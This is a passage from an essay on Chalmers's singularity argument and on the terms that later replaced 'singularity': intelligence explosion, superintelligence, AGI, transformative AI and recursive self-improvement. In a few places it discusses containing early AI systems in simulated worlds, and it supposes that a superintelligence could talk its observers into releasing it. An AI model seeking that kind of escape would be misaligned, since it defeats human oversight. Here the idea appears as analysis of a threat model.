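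Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) had already made him one of the best-known philosophers of mind, so his 59-page paper on self-improving machines probably made it less risky for less famous colleagues to write about the subject. The AI researcher Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called the paper the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity "in a respected philosophy journal". The paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, a specialist journal open to several disciplines.

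Chalmers later recalled that he first thought about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory. The idea felt like his own, though he had probably picked it up from others and had certainly come across Moravec's *Mind Children*. He argued for it on Australian television in 1996 but first encountered the word "singularity" in 1997, on Yudkowsky's website. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York spurred him to work on the subject. He went on to discuss it at universities in four countries, and his Oxford lecture in May 2010 already had the paper's title. The Summit talks were not peer-reviewed, but his led directly to a peer-reviewed article.

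Chalmers used "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion. He thought this moderate sense, between mere rapid change and literal infinity, was perhaps the core one. He admitted that the explosion might not count as a singularity in mathematics or physics, and defended the name only as "not altogether inappropriate". In 2012 he wrote that his early fascination had been with the thought of all human history converging on a single point, and that he was a little disappointed that later discussions made less of it. His own paper also makes little of it, since the explosion he describes could take decades.

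### From AI to AI++

Yudkowsky had asked for an argument with premises that a critic could deny, and Chalmers supplied one. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human;
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human;
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

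| Premise | Claim | Time allowed | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI | Within centuries | Brain emulation and evolution |
| Extension | If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Within decades | Methods that people can go on improving |
| Amplification | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Within decades | Good's reasoning about machines that design machines |

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++ within a few centuries. Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a loss of interest and an effective ban. The argument still makes a substantive claim under this condition, because a defeater has to stop someone from doing what they are able to do. If nobody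 could build a machine more intelligent than a person even in ideal circumstances, the argument would be wrong, since no defeater would be involved.

Chalmers allowed for a timescale of centuries because he distrusted forecasts of a few decades. Some were based on hardware trends, but he thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Others, such as Kurzweil's, relied on people soon being able to copy a brain, and he believed most neuroscientists found those dates too optimistic.

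### Why machines might equal people

Chalmers's first argument for the equivalence premise is about brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. People keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no limit to this progress, so he concludes that they will eventually be able to emulate a brain. The emulation would behave as intelligently as the original, and would therefore be AI.

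Several well-known arguments against AI do not affect Chalmers's argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose held that human thought goes beyond what any ordinary computer can do, and Hubert Dreyfus held that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that the machine need not be an ordinary computer. If brains use unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build something that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence only in terms of behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had experiences. A critic could still claim that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways nobody can emulate. Chalmers is a dualist about consciousness,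 but he sees little evidence for that stronger kind of dualism.

He also argues that because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument depends on a particular technique. Chalmers lists emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes, and doubts only that direct programming will succeed. This was a good judgement, since the leading systems of 2026 were produced by machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data.

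### The step that matters most

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction is the usual way to create human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Programmers can improve almost any program, and they can usually improve a learning algorithm too, so the first AI made by direct programming or machine learning should soon have a more intelligent successor.

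Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise therefore does little to support the extension premise. He was aware of this gap and suggested that emulated people, running on faster hardware and working in large groups, could search for an extendible method. This is plausible, but it assumes that their search would succeed.

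Chalmers argues for the amplification premise by supposing that an AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some amount, δ. If it can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, and each successor can do the same, a long enough series will reach AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks this thesis is perhaps the most promising part of the argument for an opponent to challenge.

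We can see how much depends on it by setting the first machine's intelligence at 1, assuming such a number makes sense, and counting how many generations it takes to reach 100.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | When it reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 107 | Generation 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never |
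| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.55 | After about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations |

Good's claim that each machine can design a better one holds in every row, but only steady gains of 10 per cent satisfy the proportionality thesis. If each gain is half the one before, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the machines keep improving for ever but never become 22 per cent more intelligent than the first. The rule in the last row has no ceiling, but the series would need almost two trillion years at one generation per second.

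Chalmers does not expect diminishing returns, because small differences in ability seem to make large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, since Turing built on many other people's work, and comparing two people does not show what a long series of designers would achieve. Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to the highest possible intelligence. That is a good reason to think machines could become much more intelligent than humans, but it does not show how hard each step would be. Finally, he argues that a modest gain in intelligence together with a huge gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

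A critic may also deny that intelligence is one thing that can increase. *The Singularity, Again*, a blog report on an early discussion among philosophers, mentions Block's suggestion that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. Chalmers's paper includes a version of the argument that avoids this problem by replacing intelligence with any ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability. This leaves the question of which other abilities rise with it. Chalmers thinks an explosion is more plausible in the capacity to do science than in the capacity to be happy, though skilled designers might learn to create happy systems.

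This version fits the AI systems of 2026 rather well, because they are much better at some tasks, including programming, than at others. It also supports a more limited conclusion, since an explosion in one ability might occur without similar gains in many others.

Chalmers says there is a structural obstacle if no useful ability can amplify itself, and a correlation obstacle if some ability does but brings nothing else that people care about. He thinks the defeaters are more likely than either, especially a decision by people or machines not to continue. When he spoke at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff discussed whether their government might try to prevent AI. They agreed that it would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Vinge had expected bans to fail for the same reason.

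### Values, virtual worlds and uploading

Chalmers then considers how people might make a singularity go well. He would prefer the first AI+ to be an emulated or enhanced human, because its basic values would be familiar. Otherwise, he thinks designers should try to give machines values that suit people. They might also make early systems unwilling to create successors, so that people could examine each generation before allowing the next. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a perfectly rational being can value anything at all. If Kant was right instead that a fully rational being would be fully moral, more intelligent machines might also be morally better, and such precautions might be unnecessary.

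Chalmers also recommends building the first systems in a simulated world and telling them as little as possible about people. He thinks this could keep people safer in the early stages but would not contain an AI++ for long, because people would have to observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and a superintelligence they observed could find a way to make them release it. AI companies have done nearly the opposite by training their systems on human writing and letting AI agents act on the internet, as Hayes and Chalmers discussed on Hayes's podcast (*Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?*, 2026).

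About two fifths of the paper concerns uploading, or moving a mind from a brain to a computer. To consider whether the upload would be conscious, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one by one with circuits that do the same job. The person's behaviour would never change. Consciousness would either vanish when a single tiny part was replaced, fade while the person insisted that nothing had changed, or remain. He finds the first two very hard to believe and concludes that the upload would probably be conscious.

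Chalmers is less sure that an upload would be the same person as the original. If a scan leaves the original alive, the copy seems to be somebody else, and it is hard to see why killing the original should change that. But a person who has 1 per cent of their brain replaced each month for 100 months does seem to survive. Chalmers is fairly confident that people could survive gradual uploading and undecided about the faster kinds. In a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a similar case, 38 per cent thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive teletransportation into a body made of new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die. The arguments about uploading do not depend on an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers (2014) published them separately in *Mind Uploading*, under a title that does not mention the singularity.

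### The symposium of 2012

The journal devoted two special issues to 26 replies, some invited and some submitted. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012), the guest editor, recalls planning the issues with Chalmers at a party after the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had spoken about the singularity. Nine of the authors were academic philosophers, eight were AI researchers, and the others included a neuroscientist, an economist, a physicist and a psychiatrist.

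Chalmers answered them in the same journal. By his rough count, four of the articles wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. The replies show that a good number of scholars were willing to discuss the claim in an academic journal under the name "singularity", but the figures don't measure academic opinion, because people who thought the subject silly were less likely to contribute.

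Chalmers questioned claims by some of the singularity's strongest supporters. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics require a singularity, because they require the universe to collapse in a way that only intelligent machines could control. Chalmers replied that most physicists would reject several steps of the argument, and that controlling the collapse might not require machines beyond the human level. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber said that his designs for self-improving programs, called Gödel machines, were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers noted that nobody had come close to implementing them and advised caution about researchers who promote their own frameworks.

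Two contributors thought people had more urgent things to discuss. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett named society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if another is more so. He thought that if the chance of a singularity within a century were only 1 per cent, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

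### Copying brains and repeating evolution

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield criticized the emulation argument. According to Awret, she held that the brain does not work by computation, and that replacing neurons one by one is logically conceivable but meaningless in practice. She also pointed out that neurons constantly adapt to new situations. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the chemistry that makes them adapt. It would need to be much more detailed, but he saw no obstacle in principle. Greenfield also worried that AI would lack understanding. Chalmers thought this did not threaten the argument either, because intelligence can be defined as understanding, and the premises then concern machines that understand more than people do.

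The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings, so a mind confined to a computer would be severely limited. Chalmers answered that designers could give the machine a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate an environment along with the brain. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky thought that copying a human being exactly might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers said that an exact copy was unnecessary, because an emulation only has to match the brain to within the ordinary fluctuations of its parts.

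Chalmers supported these replies with a timetable that he admitted was not science. He expected people to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligence, and one more for bodies and surroundings. Greenfield and Plotnitsky gave little reason to think this work would take longer. Their objections do more damage to Kurzweil, who expected good models of the whole brain by the 2020s, than to Chalmers, who could answer them easily because he had claimed much less.

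Selmer Bringsjord repeated his argument that human minds may do things no ordinary computer can, and added that ordinary computers could never create machines of a more powerful kind. Chalmers replied that AI++ need not be a more powerful kind of computer. If brains are ordinary computers, then such computers already range from mice to Einstein, and nobody has shown that Einstein is near the upper limit. If brains are something more, then nature contains the necessary processes, and engineers could use them too.

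The replies weakened the argument from evolution most. Two sympathetic contributors, Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on very few planets, anyone who wonders about this must live on one of them, so its evolution on Earth does not show that it was easy. They also gave the argument partial support by pointing to animals such as octopuses, whose intelligence evolved independently of ours. Their analysis largely persuaded Chalmers, who concluded that the argument from evolution should be secondary to the one from emulation.

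### Diminishing returns

McDermott disputed the other two premises. He argued that programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution cannot be extended indefinitely, and that hardware breakthroughs are too irregular to rely on. He also pointed out that if each generation improves by exponentially less than the one before, the series approaches a limit.

Chalmers answered that extendible methods matter only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small improvement is enough. He expected later machines to invent better methods of their own. On the mathematics, he replied that he had defined each new generation as more intelligent than the last by at least δ. This does exclude a series of shrinking gains, but McDermott could accept the definition and still ask why machines should keep achieving gains of that size. Chalmers acknowledged that the premise could still be questioned and said he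 had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible.

He added that speed might be enough even if McDermott was right. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, did in five years. He wrote that the gap between such a being and people would be at least as large as the gap between people and dogs, if not people and mice.

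Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, doubted that people could soon build machines that design machines as well as people do. Awret, the guest editor, takes his argument to be that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design, whereas Chalmers takes it to be that designing a machine more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that people could emulate a brain first and understand it later, and that evolution and machine learning need no such self-knowledge. He has been right about machine learning, since engineers have trained systems that surpass most people at many intellectual tasks without a complete theory of the human mind or of the systems themselves.

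Chalmers did not discuss diminishing returns in that answer. He complained that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might largely determine whether his arguments succeeded. The symposium therefore produced many different tests of the equivalence premise but little progress on the amplification premise, which distinguishes an intelligence explosion from ordinary progress in AI.

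At one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience challenged amplification with a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is defined as one who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The wording copies Good's, but few people would accept the conclusion. Chalmers took the parody seriously. He replied that nobody may know how to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, especially as human brains have limited capacity. Machines may well differ from pupils in both respects, but this has to be shown from facts about machines and research, since Good's reasoning has the same form in both cases.

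### Growth without an explosion

Hanson accepted the conclusion but objected that it was too weak to matter. He argued that civilization has become vastly more capable and that average IQ scores in rich countries have risen by about three points a decade. If such trends continue, he said, they will lead to superintelligence whether or not Good's argument is sound. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. Three centuries at three points a decade would add 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but not to AI++. Humanity as a whole may have surpassed its ancestors by as much as people surpass mice, but this took 100,000 years, and Chalmers saw no argument for expecting a comparable gain within a few centuries.

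Hanson did have an argument for the speed-up, and Hutter gives the figures. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every fifteen years since the industrial revolution. Another jump of similar size would make it double every month or even every week. Growth by a factor of about a million takes twenty doublings, which would take three centuries at the present rate but less than two years if the economy doubled monthly. Two earlier jumps are not much evidence for a third, but Chalmers was wrong to treat the speed-up as unsupported.

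Chalmers and Hanson were partly talking about different things. Chalmers defined AI++ by how much one system exceeds the most intelligent person, while Awret reports that Hanson preferred to measure what many minds achieve together. Hanson's measure seems more relevant to curing diseases or ending poverty, but people who worry about losing control have more reason to ask whether any single machine can outthink them.

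Hanson also thought that conflicts between people and machines would resemble those between generations, and that people could protect themselves with enforceable contracts. Chalmers doubted this, because machines far more powerful than people might gain little from human payments and have no reason to respect human law. He pointed to what has often happened to indigenous societies when stronger ones invaded.

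### What it means for intelligence to explode

Hutter agreed with essentially everything in Chalmers's paper, which argued that intelligence might explode, but thought it left open the basic question of what an explosion would look like. Hutter imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world on ever faster computers. If everything in that world sped up equally, the inhabitants would notice no change, because their thoughts would speed up along with their clocks.

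People watching from outside would see the programs act faster and faster until nobody could follow them. They might then see nothing intelligent, because an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither the programs nor the people watching experience one. The danger to those people would depend on where the computing power came from. If the programs made better use of a fixed amount of matter, people could watch in safety. If the programs turned more and more matter into computers, people would have to compete with them for it and would lose.

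Chalmers thought that both the inhabitants of the simulated world and outsiders would probably notice the explosion. The inhabitants could compare themselves with processes in their world that did not speed up, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. Outsiders would probably feel some effects even if the explosion were confined to a fixed amount of matter. These answers are reasonable, but they depend on gains in the quality of thought, which a speed explosion alone would not provide.

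Chalmers had carefully defined "singularity", but Hutter, an ally writing in the same symposium, used the word differently. Hutter's list of definitions reserves "singularity" for infinite change in a finite time, the strict sense that Chalmers had set aside. It uses "intelligence explosion" for what Chalmers calls a "singularity", a rapid rise far beyond the human level. Both believed that physics rules out the infinite kind but allows something dramatic short of it. A reader of both articles could still easily think that they disagreed about whether physics permits a singularity.

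### An argument that never needed the word

The argument entered academic philosophy. The Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations of Chalmers's paper, which is a lot for a philosophy article. In 2016 Awret included the paper in the book *The Singularity: Could Artificial Intelligence Really Out-Think Us?* The philosopher Thorstad later criticised what he called the singularity hypothesis and treated Chalmers as one of its main defenders.

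Scholars therefore did use "singularity" for their own claims, and Chalmers increased the word's academic standing in 2010. But his argument doesn't depend on it. The word appears in none of his three premises, nor in his conclusion, which is only that there will be AI++. Chalmers uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" for the same thing, so replacing the first with the second throughout the paper would not affect any step of the argument.

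Later titles suggest that it was easy to discuss the subject without the word "singularity". In March 2019, more than 1,200 people filled a hall in Brooklyn to hear Chalmers and Dennett debate much the same subject under the title *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* One event is slight evidence, and its organisers may have chosen the title, but it shows that the subject could draw a crowd without the older term.

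### What Chalmers expected and what happened

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He was more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil. In 2026 he told Hayes that as a student he would have said human-level AI might take a hundred years, and that progress over the past fifteen years had been much faster than he and many others expected. He added that people were now seriously asking whether it might arrive within five years.

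In the same conversation with Hayes, Chalmers judged that the systems were already at least as good as an average human at "all kinds of things", including mathematics, programming, writing and philosophy, and better than the average graduate student at most of these. His 2010 paper defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. By that standard, the equivalence premise had nearly come true fourteen years before the end of the period in which it would have surprised him.

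Chalmers had also changed his account of what was holding AI back. In 2010 he thought researchers lacked the right algorithms and that hardware trends were a poor guide. In 2026 he said that the 2012 breakthrough that began the current boom used a type of neural network much like earlier ones, and that the big difference was computing power. This counts in favour of people who had based their forecasts on hardware. Their dates were often wrong, but computing power turned out to matter more than Chalmers had supposed.

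Chalmers was also more pessimistic about the outcome than in 2010, when he had declined to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He told Hayes that the benefits could be amazing but the risks were "enormous", ranging from human extinction to a world with little left for people to do. He said he found it very difficult to be optimistic on balance. Neither of them used the word "singularity" in almost an hour of talking about machines that might soon surpass the best human minds.

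## Nick Bostrom's rejection of the word and the terms that replaced it

Four years after Chalmers defended "singularity" as "not altogether inappropriate", Nick Bostrom rejected the word in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). The book covers much the same subject as Chalmers's work, machines that surpass people and go on improving, and it reached a far larger audience. On the first page of the opening chapter, Bostrom tells readers not to expect a book about "technological acceleration", "exponential growth" or the other ideas that go under the name of the singularity. He soon explains that people have used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it has picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations have no bearing on his argument, so he uses more precise terms instead.

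Bostrom kept the idea of an intelligence explosion. In the next paragraph he calls it the "singularity-related idea" that interests him. Unlike Kurzweil, he gives little weight to charts of past growth, and he says there are stronger reasons to take the prospect seriously.

### Ambiguity and association

Bostrom makes two separate complaints in one sentence. The first is that the word is ambiguous. The *Singularity* entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong lists meanings that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. A writer can deal with this by saying which meaning is intended, as Chalmers did. The second complaint is about the word's associations. A definition does much less to counter these, because they affect readers before they reach the definition. The AI researcher who answered the Singularity Institute's summary with a critique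 of Kurzweil had reacted to the word alone.

The remedies also differ. A term with one meaning avoids ambiguity even if it is old or ugly, while a term that readers have no feelings about yet avoids unwanted associations even if it is vague. Bostrom had particular reason to worry about associations. Much of his book is about how superintelligence could destroy humanity and how people might prevent this, and a word that suggested utopia would have led readers to expect an optimistic book.

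Two other writers reached the same conclusion at about the same time, although they disagreed about the future. The futurist George Dvorsky and the novelist Ramez Naam debated the subject in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* on the website io9. Dvorsky was convinced that machine superintelligence would come and could be catastrophic, while Naam thought it possible but much further off than enthusiasts believed. Naam objected that a singularity is what happens when one divides by zero, and that being twice as smart as a human doesn't let a machine make itself infinitely smart. He also complained that people used the word as an answer to everything, including illness, climate change and poverty.

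Dvorsky first defended the word in its event horizon sense but in the end agreed to retire it, because "it describes what we don't know rather than what we do know". He added that its links with bad futurism had also made it fashionable to deny the idea itself. People who expect a singularity and people who doubt it could therefore both want a new word, so someone's choice of term is a poor guide to what they expect.

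The same thing had already happened to the term "artificial intelligence". Bostrom recalls that when the AI products of the 1980s disappointed their buyers, private investors began to avoid any venture labeled "artificial intelligence". Even academics and their funders came to regard "AI" as "an unwanted epithet". Researchers carried on, and the name recovered as their results improved. Bostrom also quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who thought that concern for respectability had made his younger colleagues timid and kept them on modest projects. A term can therefore lose and regain its standing while the work behind it continues, but researchers who are anxious about their reputation may give up ambitious projects as well as the term.

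### A survey that avoided the word

Bostrom was avoiding "singularity" before his book came out. In 2012 and 2013, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups of experts about the future of AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that they avoided terms already in circulation, such as "singularity", "artificial general intelligence", "cognitive system" and even "artificial intelligence", because these would associate the questionnaire with certain groups or opinions. Such associations can affect both who answers a survey and what they say.

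Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. The term was free of earlier associations, but its definition still caused problems. One expert objected that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

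They also asked how likely it was that, once such a machine existed, other machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. This is in effect a question about the speed of an intelligence explosion, though it doesn't mention one.

| Group | Replies | Median probability within 2 years | Median probability within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
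| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All replies | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

Respondents thought a sudden jump unlikely and a slower climb fairly likely. People have called both a singularity, so a question that used the word would have mixed the two. People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence were the most willing to reply and had the highest expectations. They supplied 72 of the 170 answers, which helps explain why the combined thirty-year figure is higher than any other group's.

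The new term avoided the old associations, but within four years researchers had given it a second meaning. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran with three collaborators, also asked machine-learning researchers about high-level machine intelligence, but defined it as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much harder standard than the earlier survey's, which was matching a typical person in most professions, so the forecast dates in the two surveys are for different events.

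### Intelligence explosion

Bostrom's main replacement, "intelligence explosion", was older than the word he rejected, since Good had coined it in 1965. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines it as a hypothesized event in which an AI rapidly improves from a relatively modest level to a superhuman one. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion is therefore making a claim about how fast and how far an AI will improve, but not about what the machines will do afterwards or whether people will control them.

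People still disagree about the definition of "intelligence explosion". The glossary says that recursive self-improvement is usually the imagined cause, so it allows for others. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, requires recursive self-improvement, with each AI creating a smarter one until they reach superintelligence, but it does not require the process to be fast. Some people who work on AI risk require both recursive self-improvement and a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" and also predicts what he calls a slow takeoff, which would be contradictory under that stricter definition.

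"Takeoff" is the usual word for the transition to superintelligence in discussions of its pace. In the AI Impacts glossary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" takeoff contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, because growth speeds up until it becomes hyperbolic, which means that the curve heads for infinity at a finite date. This label too can mislead, since a reader could take his forecast for the cautious alternative to a singularity.

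A fast takeoff also doesn't have to come from machines that improve themselves. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky, who had long argued that self-improvement would cause a sudden change, now thinks ordinary work by human researchers may produce large enough leaps to cause one first. That possibility fits the term "takeoff" but falls outside the website's definition of "intelligence explosion".

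### Superintelligence

"Superintelligence" refers to a level of ability. Bostrom did not invent the word, which Max More also used in the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas. In a paper that year, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far cleverer than the best human minds in almost every field, from scientific creativity to social skills. In his 2014 book, he defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

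Both definitions concern only performance, not how the intellect came about, how long that took or what its goals are. A person can therefore expect superintelligence without expecting an intelligence explosion. Researchers might, for example, reach it in small steps over two centuries.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Because speed alone could be enough to meet Bostrom's definition, it does not require the mysterious new kind of thinking that critics sometimes say the word suggests. These critics object that all anyone can point to is more speed, memory and copies. But two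 people who both predict superintelligence may have very different things in mind, such as a million competent programmers who never sleep or a mind whose ideas nobody could follow.

"Greatly" and "virtually all" also leave much to judgement. The strongest systems of late 2026 far surpass most people at mathematics but do not qualify, because they remain weak at some things that children do easily. It is less clear how many of these weaknesses they would have to lose to qualify.

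### Artificial general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but it spread through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who adopted it in the early 2000s at the suggestion of Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind. Goertzel and his allies wanted to distinguish their aim from the narrow programs that occupied most of the field. In the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Goertzel recalling that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was liable to be thought "a nutcase".

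The AI Impacts glossary defines AGI as skill at intellectual tasks across at least the range that a human can manage. Calling a system AGI in this sense means that its skills are broad, not that it can improve itself, will change the economy, or even does any particular task well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that generality and level of ability are two separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He complained that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

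OpenAI's charter of 2018 shows how the two became mixed. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which adds independence and economic value and asks for more than human level. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or become imminent, with its model Astra. Whether that is right depends on the definition:

- Agüera y Arcas and the AI researcher Peter Norvig had already announced the arrival of AGI in 2023, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.
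- Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than these models need, so for him it has not arrived.
- On the charter's test the announcement looks early, since a great deal of valuable work still needs hands.

Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

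### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the term describes the size of an effect, people can use it without deciding whether machines are intelligent, general or able to improve themselves. A superintelligence that was never used would not be transformative, but a collection of narrow tools could be if it changed the economy enough.

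Using Hanson's estimates of past growth, Bostrom calculates that after another jump of that size the world economy would double about every two weeks. Karnofsky's definition doesn't require growth that fast, but it does require a transition as important as the industrial revolution, which would be easy to notice.

The start of such a transition might be easy to miss, however. Someone in Manchester in 1780 could have described the new spinning machines accurately without knowing that an industrial revolution was under way. Businesses may also take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as More had reminded Kurzweil, so a system could have the necessary abilities for years before anyone could call it transformative. The term is therefore more useful for planning than for identifying a transformative system when it first appears.

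### Recursive self-improvement

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on their mathematics, credits the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to Yudkowsky in 2001. He meant a seed AI that would redesign itself until it surpassed people. The essay uses the term much more broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work, where an AI builds a new system without altering itself, and where the gains only multiply the speed of progress or soon fizzle out.

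In this broad sense, RSI is already happening. The essay's examples include AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code of new AI systems. Someone who says RSI has begun, as the head of OpenAI has, may mean only that a loop exists, but listeners who remember the older sense will hear a prediction that the loop will continue until it produces superintelligence.

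How far the loop runs depends on its strength. In many recent models, the capability of AI systems is a number *A* that grows at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ*, where *k* is positive.

| Value of *r* | Result of doubling *A* | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | The rate of improvement less than doubles | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | The rate doubles | Exponential |
| Above 1 | The rate more than doubles | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date |

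All three rows are cases of RSI, but only the last contains a mathematical singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a case the table omits, in which the rate of improvement is *A* log *A* and growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. This growth is a double exponential, the type of curve Kurzweil had fitted to the price of computing. Anyone who uses a model that allows only powers of *A* will miss such cases and conclude that anything faster than an exponential must end in a singularity.

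The essay's main addition is the generation time, the time it takes one AI system to produce the next. If this is always six months, only twenty generations fit into ten years. Even if each improves on the last by a larger factor than the one before, capability is finite on every date. It can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, as it did in the example of the shortening doublings. This condition is hard to meet because training a large model and running experiments take time. The essay adds that probably no one in the field expects a real infinity, since the mathematical models are only supposed to fit for a while and then fail.

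Some of these models do not describe an intelligence explosion. In them, *A* stands for efficiency, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent. Growth is hyperbolic if the benefit of adding researchers outweighs the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. The essay calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Hutter had made a similar distinction in 2012 between more computing and better thinking. A general word such as "singularity" makes this distinction easy to forget.

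*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* still uses "singularity", but only for the point where a curve goes to infinity. It remarks that futurists have given the word "an almost mystical undertone". The old mathematical meaning causes no confusion here, because the paper is full of equations and other terms are available for the process and its cause.

### One scenario and six terms

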